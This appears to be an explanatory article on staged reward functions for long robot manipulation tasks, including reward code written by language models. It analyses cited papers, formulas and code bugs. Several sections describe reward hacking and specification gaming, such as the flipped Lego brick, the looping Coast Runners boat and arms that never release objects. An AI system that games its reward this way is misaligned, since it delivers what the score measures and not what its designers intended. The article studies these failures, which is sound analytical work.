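# Staged reward functions written by language models for long robot manipulation tasks, and how they go wrong

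## Why long robot tasks need staged rewards, and what can be wrong with them

A staged reward function is a small program that scores a robot while it practises a task of several steps, such as reaching for a brick, grasping it and setting it on top of another. The score rises as the task gets closer to completion, and learning software adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise the score. Engineers have long written these functions by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models write them from a plain-English description of the task. Either way, the robot learns whatever behaviour raises the score, which may differ from what the engineer intended.

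### Learning from reward

Staged rewards are used in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Their set-up is a useful example for introducing the basic terms.

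The *state* is the situation at one moment. In the brick task, it consisted of the angles and speeds of the arm's six joints and the gripper's three fingers, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distances from the bricks to the point where the fingertips meet. An *action* is what the robot does next, here nine numbers that set the speed of each joint. The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from start to cut-off. Popov and colleagues allowed 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each, or 7.5 seconds, then restarted with the arm in a new random position. The *reward* is the number the robot receives after each step.

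Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 received 150 steps ahead adds only about 0.22 to the return. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that have no end, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Because the return is a sum, a small reward that the robot can collect at every step may add far more to it than a large one it collects once. Several of the failures below happen for this reason.

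A common training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes it as alternating between running the current policy to gather data and adjusting the policy over several rounds on that data. Past a limit, moving the policy further from the one that gathered the data no longer improves the training objective.

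Most of this practice happens in a physics simulator, because a simulator can run hundreds of millions of steps and a real arm cannot. The simulator also holds the exact position of every object, every contact and every joint angle, and reward code can read these values directly. Roboticists call this information *privileged state* because a real robot usually lacks it. Popov and colleagues note, for example, that a laboratory might need extra instruments to find the two bricks on a real table.

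### The odds of finishing by chance

The simplest reward for stacking bricks is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. This *sparse reward* is comparatively hard to get wrong because it specifies only the goal. But a new policy moves more or less at random, and until it happens to finish the whole task, every episode returns zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

Suppose a task has five stages, the robot is rewarded only for completing all five, and random movement completes each stage with probability 0.05 once the robot has reached it. All five succeed in the same episode with probability 0.05⁵, or about once in 3.2 million episodes. At 7.5 seconds an episode, the first reward takes about 278 days of robot time on average, and there is a 37% chance that 3.2 million episodes pass without a single success. A first success at stage one alone takes about 20 episodes on average,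 or two and a half minutes.

The calculation assumes that the chance of completing a stage is always 0.05, however the robot got through the earlier ones. In real tasks, the stages are not independent. Popov and colleagues point out that stacking depends on having picked up the brick in a sensible way, so an awkward grasp in the second stage can make the last much less likely to succeed. The 3.2 million is therefore a rough figure, but each extra stage still multiplies the wait.

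Rewarding each stage separately makes the numbers of tries roughly add instead of multiply. Once the policy completes stage one reliably, it reaches stage two in nearly every episode and needs about 20 tries to complete that by luck, then about 20 more for stage three. Five stages take around 100 episodes, plus the practice needed to turn each lucky success into a dependable skill, which in reality takes much longer.

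Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) still cite this difficulty as the reason for their staged design in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. They say that learning from a success signal at the end of a long task makes exploration inefficient and requires a lot of robot practice.

### What a staged reward adds

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) divides the task of opening a cabinet door into three stages: approaching the handle, grasping it and pulling the door, and letting go while the door stays still. Two yes-or-no tests on the simulator's state show which stage the robot has reached: whether it has grasped the handle, and whether the door is open far enough. A reward based only on the stage number improves on the sparse one, but it is constant within each stage, so a gripper 40 centimetres from the handle gets the same reward as one a centimetre away.

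So a staged reward normally has two ingredients. A *stage bonus* pays a larger amount for completing a stage, either once or at every step while the stage stays complete. A *within-stage reward* pays a graded amount for progress inside the current stage, such as closeness of the gripper to the handle. Yang and colleagues combine the two in a formula that is about as simple as these things get:

reward = k/K + p/K

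The reward at each step is (k + p)/K, where K is the number of stages, k is the number the robot has completed, and p is its progress through the current stage, from 0 to 1. Full success earns 1. In a five-stage task, a robot that has finished two stages and is halfway through the third earns 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 at that step. Because p is divided by K, progress within a stage never earns more than the start of the next stage. Mu and colleagues use a similar ordering, scaling their within-stage term so that any state in a later stage has a higher reward than any state in an earlier one.

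The brick-stacking reward of Popov and colleagues is an early hand-written case, with all its numbers published:

| What the code checks | Kind of term | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertip meeting point is inside a box around the first brick | Stage bonus | 0.125 |
| First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | Stage bonus | 0.25 |
| Bricks are stacked | Final success | 1.00 |
| Distance from fingertips to first brick | Within-stage | 0 to 0.125 |
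| Distance from the grasped brick to its place on the second brick | Within-stage | 0.25 to 0.5 |

They trained ten policies on each of several versions of the reward, using an algorithm other than PPO. With only the final reward, none learned the full task. When a bonus for grasping was added, policies learned to grasp, but slowly. A further bonus for reaching the brick made them learn to grasp much sooner, but they didn't progress beyond that. Policies learned to stack only with all five reward terms.

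Another remedy is to change where practice episodes start. The same team started each episode at some point along a successful attempt recorded from an already trained controller, and all ten policies learned to stack within a million steps using only the sparse reward. This method needs a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task, and often neither is available.

### How the brick reward went wrong

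Popov and colleagues also list three failures they ran into while designing these terms. In one, the arm learned a grasp from the reaching and grasping terms that was no use for stacking. In another, the arm kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. In the third, the arm flipped the brick over.

The flipped brick has become a standard example in AI safety, and retellings differ on the details. The original paper says only that the code calculated the grasping reward with "the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a blog post from the AI company DeepMind, identify the point as the brick's bottom face. The arm received a fixed reward once that face was more than 3 cm up, as one of the post's authors clarified in a reply to a reader under the copy on the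 LessWrong forum. The post's own wording suggests, wrongly, that the reward grew with the face's height. The published table shows that the rule assumed a brick could be 3 cm up only if the arm was holding it. But an overturned brick has its underside on top, high enough to trigger the reward, and turning a brick over is much easier than lifting it and placing it on another. The paper covers the three failures in one sentence and a video and does not report how often each occurred, so they show what can happen but give little indication of how common it is.

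Three different problems are tangled together in this story, and people often use one name for all of them.

*Reward misspecification* is a difference between what a reward function rewards and what its designer wants. The grasping term rewarded a high underside, but the designers wanted a grasp. This fault was in the code before training began, and such a fault may go unnoticed for a long time. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers tend to picture certain training situations and write a reward that works in those, but that can lead to unwanted behaviour in others. They suggest treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer pictured.

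*Reward hacking* happens when a policy gets more of the specified reward by behaving in a way that serves the intended goal less well. It requires both an error in the reward and a policy that has learned to exploit it. For example, a policy that lifts the brick the right way up also earns the faulty grasping reward, but watching it would not reveal the error. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a stronger learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would have missed, so the same slightly wrong reward can become more harmful as algorithms improve.

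A reward can also be correct but too hard to learn from. The sparse stacking reward specified the right goal and left nothing to exploit, but no policy ever received it. Calling this misspecification would lead an engineer to change a goal that is already correct, when the policy needs more guidance or an easier starting point.

The arm that would not let go is a less obvious case, but the published reward values help to classify it. If releasing the brick takes ten steps with no reward, the robot gives up 2.5, at 0.25 a step. Each step with the bricks stacked then gives a reward of 1, which is 0.75 more than holding, so the robot makes up the loss within four steps. Ignoring the discount, the best policy under those values does stack the bricks. The failure therefore looks like a learning problem, in which the robot loses reward by letting go before it has ever received the reward for stacking.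 The values may have been different when the failure occurred. If the final reward of 1 were given only once, holding the brick for 100 steps would earn 25 and stacking would earn 1, so the reward would be plainly misspecified.

Each term that a staged reward adds to make a task easier to learn may also test the wrong condition or give too much reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe an example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. Designers added rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and the trained boat went in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Potential-based shaping, one family of added rewards, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but handwritten rewards seldom take this form.

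### Writing rewards by trial and error

Getting the terms right by hand takes a lot of work. Mu and colleagues report that the human-written reward for the cabinet door ran to more than 100 lines of code, with ten candidate terms and many hand-picked numbers. People usually find such numbers by guessing, training, watching the result and guessing again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed work on self-driving cars and found that the reward was tuned this way in all eight papers whose authors described their process.

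Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found the same habit in 92% of 24 practitioners and then tested its effects. They gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a tiny grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. The participants chose an algorithm, its settings and only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

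Even so, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards (83%) worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, and the problems appeared when the two were as far apart as possible. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these values is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step, since walking to the food risks the −1. The values look reasonable as a ranking of the conditions, and 83% of the 30 participants talked about ranking states this way, but only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. It is easy to make the same mistake with a stage bonus given at every step.

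The experiment also showed that whether a reward works can depend on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions and compared the rewards' rankings after lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, with the learning algorithm unchanged. The rank correlation was 0.07, so knowing how well a reward did under one setting was almost no help in predicting how it would do under the other. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a reward that performed much better than their submission under at least one standard algorithm.

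The 53% should not be read as an error rate for robot rewards, because the participants had only an hour and were filling in four numbers for a grid, not controlling a robot arm. But they knew the true score exactly, and a hand-written robot reward has many more values to get wrong. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the manual process as slow, brittle and dominated by trial and error. They say it is difficult because one number has to combine several competing aims. A humanoid robot that pushes a heavy box must walk, keep its balance, make contact and push smoothly, and too much weight on any one of these disrupts the others.

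### The test suites

Researchers compare reward functions on shared collections of tasks. These collections include a *success signal*, which tests whether the robot completed the task and is separate from the reward function. Five of these collections recur in work on staged and generated rewards.

- ManiSkill is a simulator and task collection for robot manipulation, with many object variants of each task. Mu and colleagues used more than 1,000 variants of picking and placing, opening cabinet doors and turning taps, and Lee and colleagues used 12 tabletop tasks, among them plugging in a charger.
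- Meta-World has 50 mostly short tabletop tasks for a single simulated arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Yang and colleagues used eight of them, with randomised starting positions.
- RLBench offers 100 tasks for a simulated arm, from touching a target to household jobs of several steps, such as putting a tray in an oven.
- FurnitureBench is about assembling small 3D-printed furniture with a real arm, through long sequences of grasping, inserting and screwing, and has a matching simulator.
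- MiniGrid contains no robot arm at all. An agent moves through rooms on a flat grid, picks up keys and opens doors, which makes it a cheap place to study tasks whose steps must come in the right order.

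## How a language model turns a task description into staged reward code

An engineer first describes the scene in text, because the language model cannot inspect the simulator where the robot will train. The model then splits the task into stages and writes code that rewards progress in each one. Finally, the engineer runs the code to see whether it works at all.

Three systems follow this procedure in different ways. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 chooses from a short list of ready-made reward terms. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes complete reward functions in Python. *RoboHorizon* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2025) is designed for longer tasks and uses one model call to write a plan and a second to turn the plan into code.

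| | Yu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Scene description | List of objects and reward functions | Outline of the simulator in Python | Objects, and the test for completing each stage |
| Model calls | Two | One, plus corrections | Two |
| Who splits the task | The user, one instruction at a time | The model, while writing the code | The model, in a written plan |
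| Output | Settings for fixed terms | Free-form code | Free-form code with stage bonuses |
| What uses the reward | A real-time planner | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning from camera images, with demonstrations |

The 2023 systems used early versions of GPT-4, so their error rates may well be higher than those of newer models.

### Describing the scene

Reward code reads values such as the position of a cube or the angle of a lid, so the model needs to know their names in the simulator. The shortest kind of description just lists the objects and functions the model can use. For a robot arm with a five-fingered hand, Yu and colleagues listed a few objects (an apple, a bowl, a drawer handle) and a handful of functions. One function rewards bringing two objects together, and others reward reaching a given height, tilt or degree of opening. The prompt also has rules against inventing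 objects or functions. Performance fell when the team removed all the rules except those about the format of the answer.

Xie and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 an outline of the simulator written as Python classes, which are templates that group related values and functions. A cube, for example, has a position, a velocity and a function that checks whether it is at rest. The robot has finger positions, joint angles and a function that checks whether it is grasping a given object. They chose Python because it is more compact than a flat list of variables and because language models have trained on a lot of it.

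Their prompt also lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward, such as the distance from gripper to object and a penalty on large movements. It includes advice to write a staged reward with nested if-else statements, which run different code depending on whether a condition holds. An expert has to write the outline for each simulator, but after that a new task needs little more than a one-sentence description.

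In Chen and colleagues' example, the robot must open a shoebox and put two shoes on the table. Their task description defines when each stage is complete. The box is open when the lid's joint is at 90 degrees, and a shoe is out when the simulator detects it on the table. Writing these criteria takes more work for every new task, but it means a person decides what "done" means, whereas Xie and colleagues often left GPT-4 to pick the thresholds.

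### Splitting the task into stages

One call to the language model can produce both the plan and the code. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain the task step by step before writing the reward function.

Yu and colleagues separated the two jobs. Their first call fills in a form with sentences such as "the palm should move close to" followed by a choice of objects. The second call turns the completed form into code. They also tested a version without the first call, and the attempts they print for turning on a tap show what went wrong. The two-call version rewarded the hand for approaching the handle as well as for opening the tap. With the default weights, one of its rewards comes to:

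reward = −5 × (distance from palm to handle)² − 10 × (1 − fraction open)²

The one-call version left out the distance, so its reward stays at −10 wherever the hand goes, until something moves the handle by chance. The function appears to give graded feedback but still has the sparse-reward problem. The one-call version often made the same mistake with a drawer. On 11 of 17 tasks, the two-call version had a clearly higher success rate than the alternatives, and on the other six its rate was similar.

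Chen and colleagues borrowed the two-call structure and wrote new prompts for it. For the shoebox task, GPT-4o's plan was to open the lid, move the first shoe, move the second shoe and check the result. A plan like this is short enough for a person to read before the model writes any code.

But the code from the second call may not match the plan from the first. The original description counted the task as complete once both shoes were on the table. GPT-4o's plan added that the gripper must be empty, but the reward code that Chen and colleagues print does not check this. The next section examines the code's other faults. The team did not compare two calls with one, so the evidence for the extra call comes from short tasks and a 2023 model. A newer model might include the drawer handle without the extra call.

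Language to Rewards produces a reward for one stage at a time and relies on the user to divide the task into stages and move between them. To have a robot put an apple in a drawer, a user gave four instructions in turn: open the drawer, put the apple inside, let go and move away, and close the drawer. Each instruction produced a new reward that replaced the last, and the user decided when to give the next one. Yu and colleagues list the lack of rewards that change over time as a limitation.

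### Fixed terms or free-form code

Every reward in Language to Rewards has the same form:

reward = −(w₁e₁² + w₂e₂² + w₃e₃² + …)

Each e is the difference between a quantity and its target, such as between an apple's height and the height the user asked for. Each w is a weight that sets how much that difference matters. GPT-4 picks the terms and their targets. There is little code to get wrong, and the reward is highest when every quantity is at its target.

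This form also suits the planner, MuJoCo MPC. At each control step, the planner uses the simulator to find a sequence of actions that should score well over a short period. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner plans again from the new state. Nothing has to be trained, so users can watch the behaviour straight away and correct it in words.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on nine tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for the arm. They generated ten rewards per task and ran each one 50 times. They report that the system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a method in which the language model wrote programs from ready-made movements. The arm's tasks were all short, such as lifting an object or opening a drawer, so the 90% result is weak evidence of how well the system would handle long sequences.

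A fixed sum of terms cannot express a condition such as "reward lifting only once the robot has grasped the cube". To test how much this matters, Xie and colleagues took rewards that human experts had written for six ManiSkill tasks, deleted all the if-else statements and added up the remaining terms. Policies trained on these sums did about as well as those trained on GPT-4's rewards at lifting a cube, moving a cube to a target and turning a tap. They failed at the three harder tasks, which were opening a cabinet door, opening a cabinet drawer and pushing a chair.

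This is fairly direct evidence that stages help, since both versions of each reward came from the same expert code. It probably overstates the effect somewhat, because deleting the conditions also changes the balance between the remaining terms, and Xie and colleagues do not report adjusting the weights to compensate.

Free-form code can also use more detailed measurements. An office chair has no single point that a robot should approach, so GPT-4's code for pushing one measured the distance to many points on its surface. When Xie and colleagues adapted the Language to Rewards prompt to their own setup, it was effective on only two ManiSkill tasks, partly because Language to Rewards treats each object as a point.

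This freedom makes feedback slower. Xie and colleagues trained a new policy on each reward, which took about half an hour for a Meta-World task and up to ten hours for a ManiSkill task on a single graphics card. Users might not notice a mistake until the next day, while users of the planner would notice it within seconds.

### Example code in the prompt

A prompt may also include a finished reward function from another task. Text2Reward searches a library for the task with the most similar instruction and adds that task's reward code to the prompt. Xie and colleagues removed the expert's solution to the current task from the library so that GPT-4 could not copy it.

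The effect is easy to see in the task of lifting a cube by 20 centimetres. Without an example, GPT-4 labelled parts of its code "Stage 1", "Stage 2" and so on, but the code added all of them together at every step. Apart from two small terms, the reward was:

reward = −0.4 × distance to cube + 0.2 if grasped − 0.4 × height error

With distances in metres, lifting the cube all the way adds only about 0.07 to the reward per step, while grasping it adds 0.2. The height term also applies whether or not the robot is holding the cube.

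When the prompt included an example, GPT-4 wrote a properly staged reward. The robot earns up to 1 for approaching the cube, 1 for grasping it and up to 1 for its height, which counts only while the robot is grasping the cube. Under this reward, lifting adds about 0.76 per step. Once the cube is high enough and the arm is still, the reward becomes 5. The prompts with and without the example both advised using nested if-else statements, so the example had more influence than the advice.

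Language models can also copy reward values from the examples in their prompts. In the expert's code for moving a cube to a target, a grasp earns 1 and success earns 5. In the expert's code for lifting a cube, the values are 0.25 and 2.25. GPT-4's code swaps the two pairs, using 0.25 and 2.25 for moving and 1 and 5 for lifting. GPT-4 most likely copied the numbers from whichever example it was given, although Xie and colleagues suggest that language models can tune such values as well as design the structure.

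An unsuitable example can make the generated reward worse. GPT-4 sometimes wrote better rewards without an example for turning a tap and opening a cabinet door. For the door, Xie and colleagues attribute this to a missing reward for the door's movement, although the sample they print includes one. The same sample omits the expert's final stage, which requires the door to come to rest. They report that this omission made the task easier to learn, with the robot finishing "in a slightly different manner". A generated reward may therefore appear to train faster because it requires less of the robot.

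Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o even more help. The example code in their shoebox prompt is a reward for opening the box, which is the first stage of the task itself. GPT-4o reproduced it with the same numbers, so only the part about the shoes was new. The full reward looks like this:

| Situation | Kind of term | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Box not yet open | Within-stage | Up to 2, depending on the lid's angle |
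| Box open | Stage bonus | 5 |
| Shoe not held | Within-stage | Up to 1, depending on the gripper's distance |
| Shoe held | Smaller bonus plus within-stage | 1 to 2, depending on the shoe's distance from the target |
| Shoe on the table | Stage bonus | 4 |

The code scores the two shoes separately and keeps giving all the bonuses at every step. With the box open and both shoes on the table, the robot receives a reward of 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 per step. The larger stage bonuses follow the prompt's instruction to give a large reward for completing a stage.

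### Running the code and correcting it

The first test is whether the code runs. Xie and colleagues generated 100 reward functions without examples in the prompt and 100 with them, and checked each one by hand. Without examples, 87 ran without error; with examples, 90 did. The most common mistake was using a value that belongs to a different kind of object, which occurred in six functions generated without examples and four generated with them. Other functions referred to values that do not exist, contained faulty syntax or mismatched arrays, or imported the wrong package.

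These errors are easy to fix because Python usually stops and prints a message. Xie and colleagues sent the message back to GPT-4 and asked for a correction, repeating this until the code ran. The error rate fell from about 10% to nearly zero. However, code that runs may still reward the wrong thing, which Python does not detect.

To catch some of these cases, Xie and colleagues showed a person videos of the trained robot and its learning curve, but no code. They tried this on stacking one cube on another, which GPT-4's first attempts did not solve reliably. In their published example, the person wrote that the robot stacked the cube but didn't release it.

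Under the first reward, a robot holding the cube in place earns nearly 3 per step: 1 for being close, 1 for the grasp and 1 for the cube's position. If it lets go, its reward drops to about 1 until the cube is at rest, then rises to 5. The Lego-stacking arm that did not let go had the same learning problem.

GPT-4's revision was meant to add 3 for releasing the cube and subtract 3 for holding on. Both terms are inside a block that runs only while the robot is holding the cube, so the robot never receives the 3 for releasing it. The deduction still works, and the robot began to succeed some of the time. The viewer then asked for a denser reward to make the behaviour more stable. When the first version came from a prompt with an example, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. The gain was smaller when the prompt had no example.

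Feedback also helps when the instruction is vague. When GPT-4 was told to make a four-legged robot lie down, the robot trained on its reward ended up the wrong way round, and one sentence of feedback corrected this. But every round of feedback needs a new training run, and in these experiments the researchers gave the feedback themselves. Eureka, another system from 2023, automates the cycle of training and revision, as a later section describes.

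### Comparisons with hand-written rewards

Text2Reward's main test covered 17 manipulation tasks, ten from Meta-World and seven from ManiSkill. On 13 of them, policies trained on GPT-4's rewards learned about as well as, or better than, policies trained on rewards written by experts. Xie and colleagues report clear improvements on four tasks, in either learning speed or final success.

If anything, the comparison favours the experts, because Xie and colleagues chose the training settings that worked best with the expert rewards and kept them for GPT-4's. Booth and colleagues' grid-world experiment showed how much such settings can change the ranking of rewards, so GPT-4's rewards might have done better with settings chosen for them. But most of the 17 tasks are short. Stacking cubes, which involves reaching, grasping, placing and releasing, is among the longest, and it was the one that needed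 human feedback.

RoboHorizon is a better test of long tasks. Chen and colleagues used four short and six longer tasks from RLBench, plus three furniture-assembly tasks from FurnitureBench. They count two steps in each short task and four to eleven in each long one. The strongest of their five baselines was MV-MWM, an earlier system that also learns from several cameras and was trained on hand-written rewards. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs. The separate averages for the two groups of long tasks are calculated from the published results.

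| Tasks | RoboHorizon | MV-MWM | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short tasks | 75.58% | 50.23% | 25.35 |
| Nine long tasks | 45.47% | 16.23% | 29.23 |
| Six of these from RLBench | 41.4% | 4.9% | 36.5 |
| Three of these from FurnitureBench | 53.6% | 38.9% | 14.7 |

The abstract gives the gap on short tasks as 23.35 points, which appears to be a misprint. The gaps are large, but the generated reward is only one of several differences between the two systems.

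One difference is how they process images. Both systems train a network to reconstruct mostly hidden camera images, so that it learns to represent the scene. RoboHorizon first cuts recorded demonstrations into segments where the arm almost stops, and trains on those segments. It also trains a *world model*, a network that predicts how the scene and the reward will change, and the policy practises on these predictions. Chen and colleagues match the length of the practice sequences to that of the segments, which earlier systems did not do.

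Demonstrations make the result even harder to interpret. Training starts with 50 recorded demonstrations of each short task and 100 of each long one, seen from every camera. An extra loss term, the imitation loss, trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. The policy might therefore complete a stage by imitation even if that stage's reward were poor. Chen and colleagues say the main baselines had the same amount of training data, but don't say whether those baselines also used the imitation loss.

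Chen and colleagues also gave the baselines GPT-4o's within-stage rewards without the stage bonuses. The baselines improved somewhat, but only slightly on long tasks, and all of them stayed below RoboHorizon. They take this as support for the stage bonuses. It may be, but the baselines still had different visual representations, so the remaining gap has at least two possible causes. Giving the same baselines the complete staged reward would have been a cleaner test.

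One of the two ablations (experiments that remove a single component) comes close to that test. It keeps the generated reward but replaces RoboHorizon's image processing with MV-MWM's. The other keeps RoboHorizon's image processing but uses a hand-written reward. The version with the generated reward did better on four of the nine long tasks: taking shoes out of a box, putting shoes in a box, shelving books and putting an item in a drawer. The version with RoboHorizon's image processing did better on the other five, which were emptying a container, putting cups in a cabinet and all three furniture tasks.

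The generated reward mattered more in four tasks, and the image processing in five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when objects are spread out, and image processing when they are crowded together. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the nine results. The value of the generated reward also depends on how good the hand-written one was, and they don't print that code or say how much work went into it. They also found that only GPT-4o reliably wrote correct plans and rewards for every task.

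### Rating actions while the robot learns

A language model can also guide training without writing code, by judging the robot's options as it learns. Triantafyllidis, Christianos and Li (2023), in *Intrinsic Language-Guided Exploration for Complex Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, tried this on a simulated laboratory task in which a robot had to retrieve a vial, place it in a rack and move it onto a conveyor belt. The robot already had seven trained skills, and a separate policy had to learn which to use and when.

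Once per second, software described the scene to GPT-4 in words, saying which objects were present. GPT-4 then rated each of the seven skills from 0 to 1. The policy trained on this sum:

reward = task reward + λ × w × rating of the chosen skill

The policy receives a sparse task reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence. λ sets the overall strength of GPT-4's ratings, and w shrinks steadily during training, so the ratings count most at the start, when the policy needs guidance, and less as it learns from the task reward.

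If GPT-4 took a second to rate each step, a million steps would take more than 11 days. The program therefore stored every rating and reused it whenever the same description came up. This works because each description consists of a few yes-or-no facts, which limits how many different descriptions there can be. Storing ratings would save almost nothing if the policy controlled the arm directly, because the exact position of a gripper hardly ever repeats. Reward code reads such positions at every step without calling the language model again.

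Triantafyllidis and colleagues found that their method did much better on the laboratory task than the sparse reward alone or any of three standard ways of rewarding a robot for exploring. They also tried having the robot simply use whichever skill GPT-4 rated highest, but the robot made too many mistakes, even when they asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. The ratings were too unreliable to control the robot but good enough to guide its learning, because the policy could learn from the task reward which ones were wrong.

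A faulty term in reward code stays at full strength throughout training unless someone makes it fade, whereas a bad rating loses its influence over time. Fading helps only if the policy reaches the final goal before the guidance runs out. The ratings worked about equally well with weights (λ) from 0.001 to 0.1, but performance on the laboratory task suffered at a weight of 1, where a single rating could be worth as much as finishing the task. Reward code is easier to inspect than ratings because an engineer can read every condition and number in it before training starts.

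## Checking the reward code before training

A person can check a reward function by hand in under an hour without a simulator, whereas Chen and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics card to train their system. The person chooses a few situations, calculates the reward the code would give in each, and sees whether the better situations score higher. They also add up the reward over time for several possible robot behaviors, including ones that achieve nothing useful.

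RoboHorizon's shoebox reward is good to practise on because the paper's appendix includes the prompts, the plan and the code. The code has several faults. For example, it rewards the robot for holding a shoe far from where the shoe should go.

The code that Chen and colleagues used in training may differ from the version printed in their paper. They last revised the paper in January 2025 and do not appear to have released the code. They built it on MV-MWM, whose own paper describes its reward loosely. *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines the hand-made reward as the distance between the gripper and the next point it should reach. Taken literally, this rewards the arm for staying away from that point. The arm learned the tasks, so the real code presumably uses the negative of the distance. Seo and colleagues warn in the notes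 published with their code that even this code might not perfectly reproduce the paper's results.

### Missing lines

The shoebox function adds up three parts, one for the lid and one for each shoe. In each part, if-else statements choose which reward applies. For the lid, the robot should get up to 2 per step while the box is closed and 5 once it is open.

In text copies of the paper, the "else" before the 5 is missing. Without it, Python would add the 5 while the box was still closed. A robot that had almost opened the lid would get 7 per step, and opening it fully would lower the reward. The part for the first shoe is also missing an "else". The example code in the prompt and the part for the second shoe both have theirs, so software most likely dropped the missing words when it extracted the text from the PDF. The text copies also lack the lines that create the function's list of messages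 and return the total, perhaps for the same reason.

An automatic test would catch only some of these errors. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each generated function on dummy inputs before training, in a restricted environment that allows only basic operations, and allows up to three retries if the function fails. This would catch the missing list, because Python stops when code adds to a list that does not exist, but not the missing "else" before the 5, because that line still runs and produces a number. Someone would have to find that error by comparing the reward for an open box with the reward for a closed one.

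The rest of this section assumes that the missing lines are in place.

### The sign of each term

While the robot is holding a shoe, the code gives it 1 for the grasp plus a term labelled as a reward for moving towards the target:

reward for a held shoe = 1 + (1 − exp(−d))

Here d is the distance from the shoe to the target in metres, and exp(−d) is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as d grows. Subtracting it from 1 reverses the direction, so the reward grows as the shoe gets further away. The corrected version is:

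reward for a held shoe = 1 + exp(−d)

| Distance from shoe to target | Printed reward per step | Corrected reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 m | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 m | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 0 m | 1.00 | 2.00 |

GPT-4o's code uses exp(−d) correctly for the distance from the gripper to each shoe but incorrectly in another place, and the error appears for both shoes.

Even with this flaw, the best policy still places the shoe if rewards continue for long enough afterwards. If the robot carries the shoe 0.5 metres to the target at a steady speed over 20 steps, it earns about 3.6 less reward during the move than it would by holding the shoe still. Once the shoe is in place, the robot gets 4 per step instead of 1.39 and makes up the loss within two steps.

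But a robot that has never placed a shoe has not encountered the 4, and its reward falls as it carries the shoe towards the target. A constant reward for holding the shoe would be better because it wouldn't push the robot away from the target. The term is misspecified, but it mainly makes the right behaviour harder to find.

### Comparing the code with the plan

The code departs from GPT-4o's plan in several ways.

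The reward code for the shoe task never checks that the gripper is empty at the end. For each shoe, it first tests whether a sensor detects the shoe at the target and, if so, gives a reward of 4, even if the robot is still holding the shoe. The robot has to release the first shoe to pick up the second, but it could hold the second inside the sensor's range indefinitely and still get the full reward of 13 per step. Requiring an empty gripper before giving the last 4 would fix this, but it would also bring back the difficulty that the Lego-stacking arm had with releasing an object.

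The code also rewards the robot for approaching the shoes before the box is open. A closed lid would normally prevent the robot from grasping them, but the robot can still collect the approach rewards by hovering above the box. These total 1.64 per step when the robot is 20 centimetres from each shoe. If it moves to the edge of the lid, 40 centimetres from each shoe, they fall to 1.34.

Nothing in the code rewards the gripper for approaching the lid. The lid's reward depends only on its angle, so if a closed lid counts as zero degrees, the reward stays at about 0.42 until something moves the lid. Yu and colleagues' system made the same mistake with a tap when it wrote code without a plan. Here the plan included moving towards the box, and the prompt contained an instruction to increase the reward as the gripper gets closer to its target. But the example code in the prompt rewarded only the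 angle, and GPT-4o copied it. A better version would reward closeness to the edge of the lid while the box is closed, and start rewarding closeness to the shoes once it is open.

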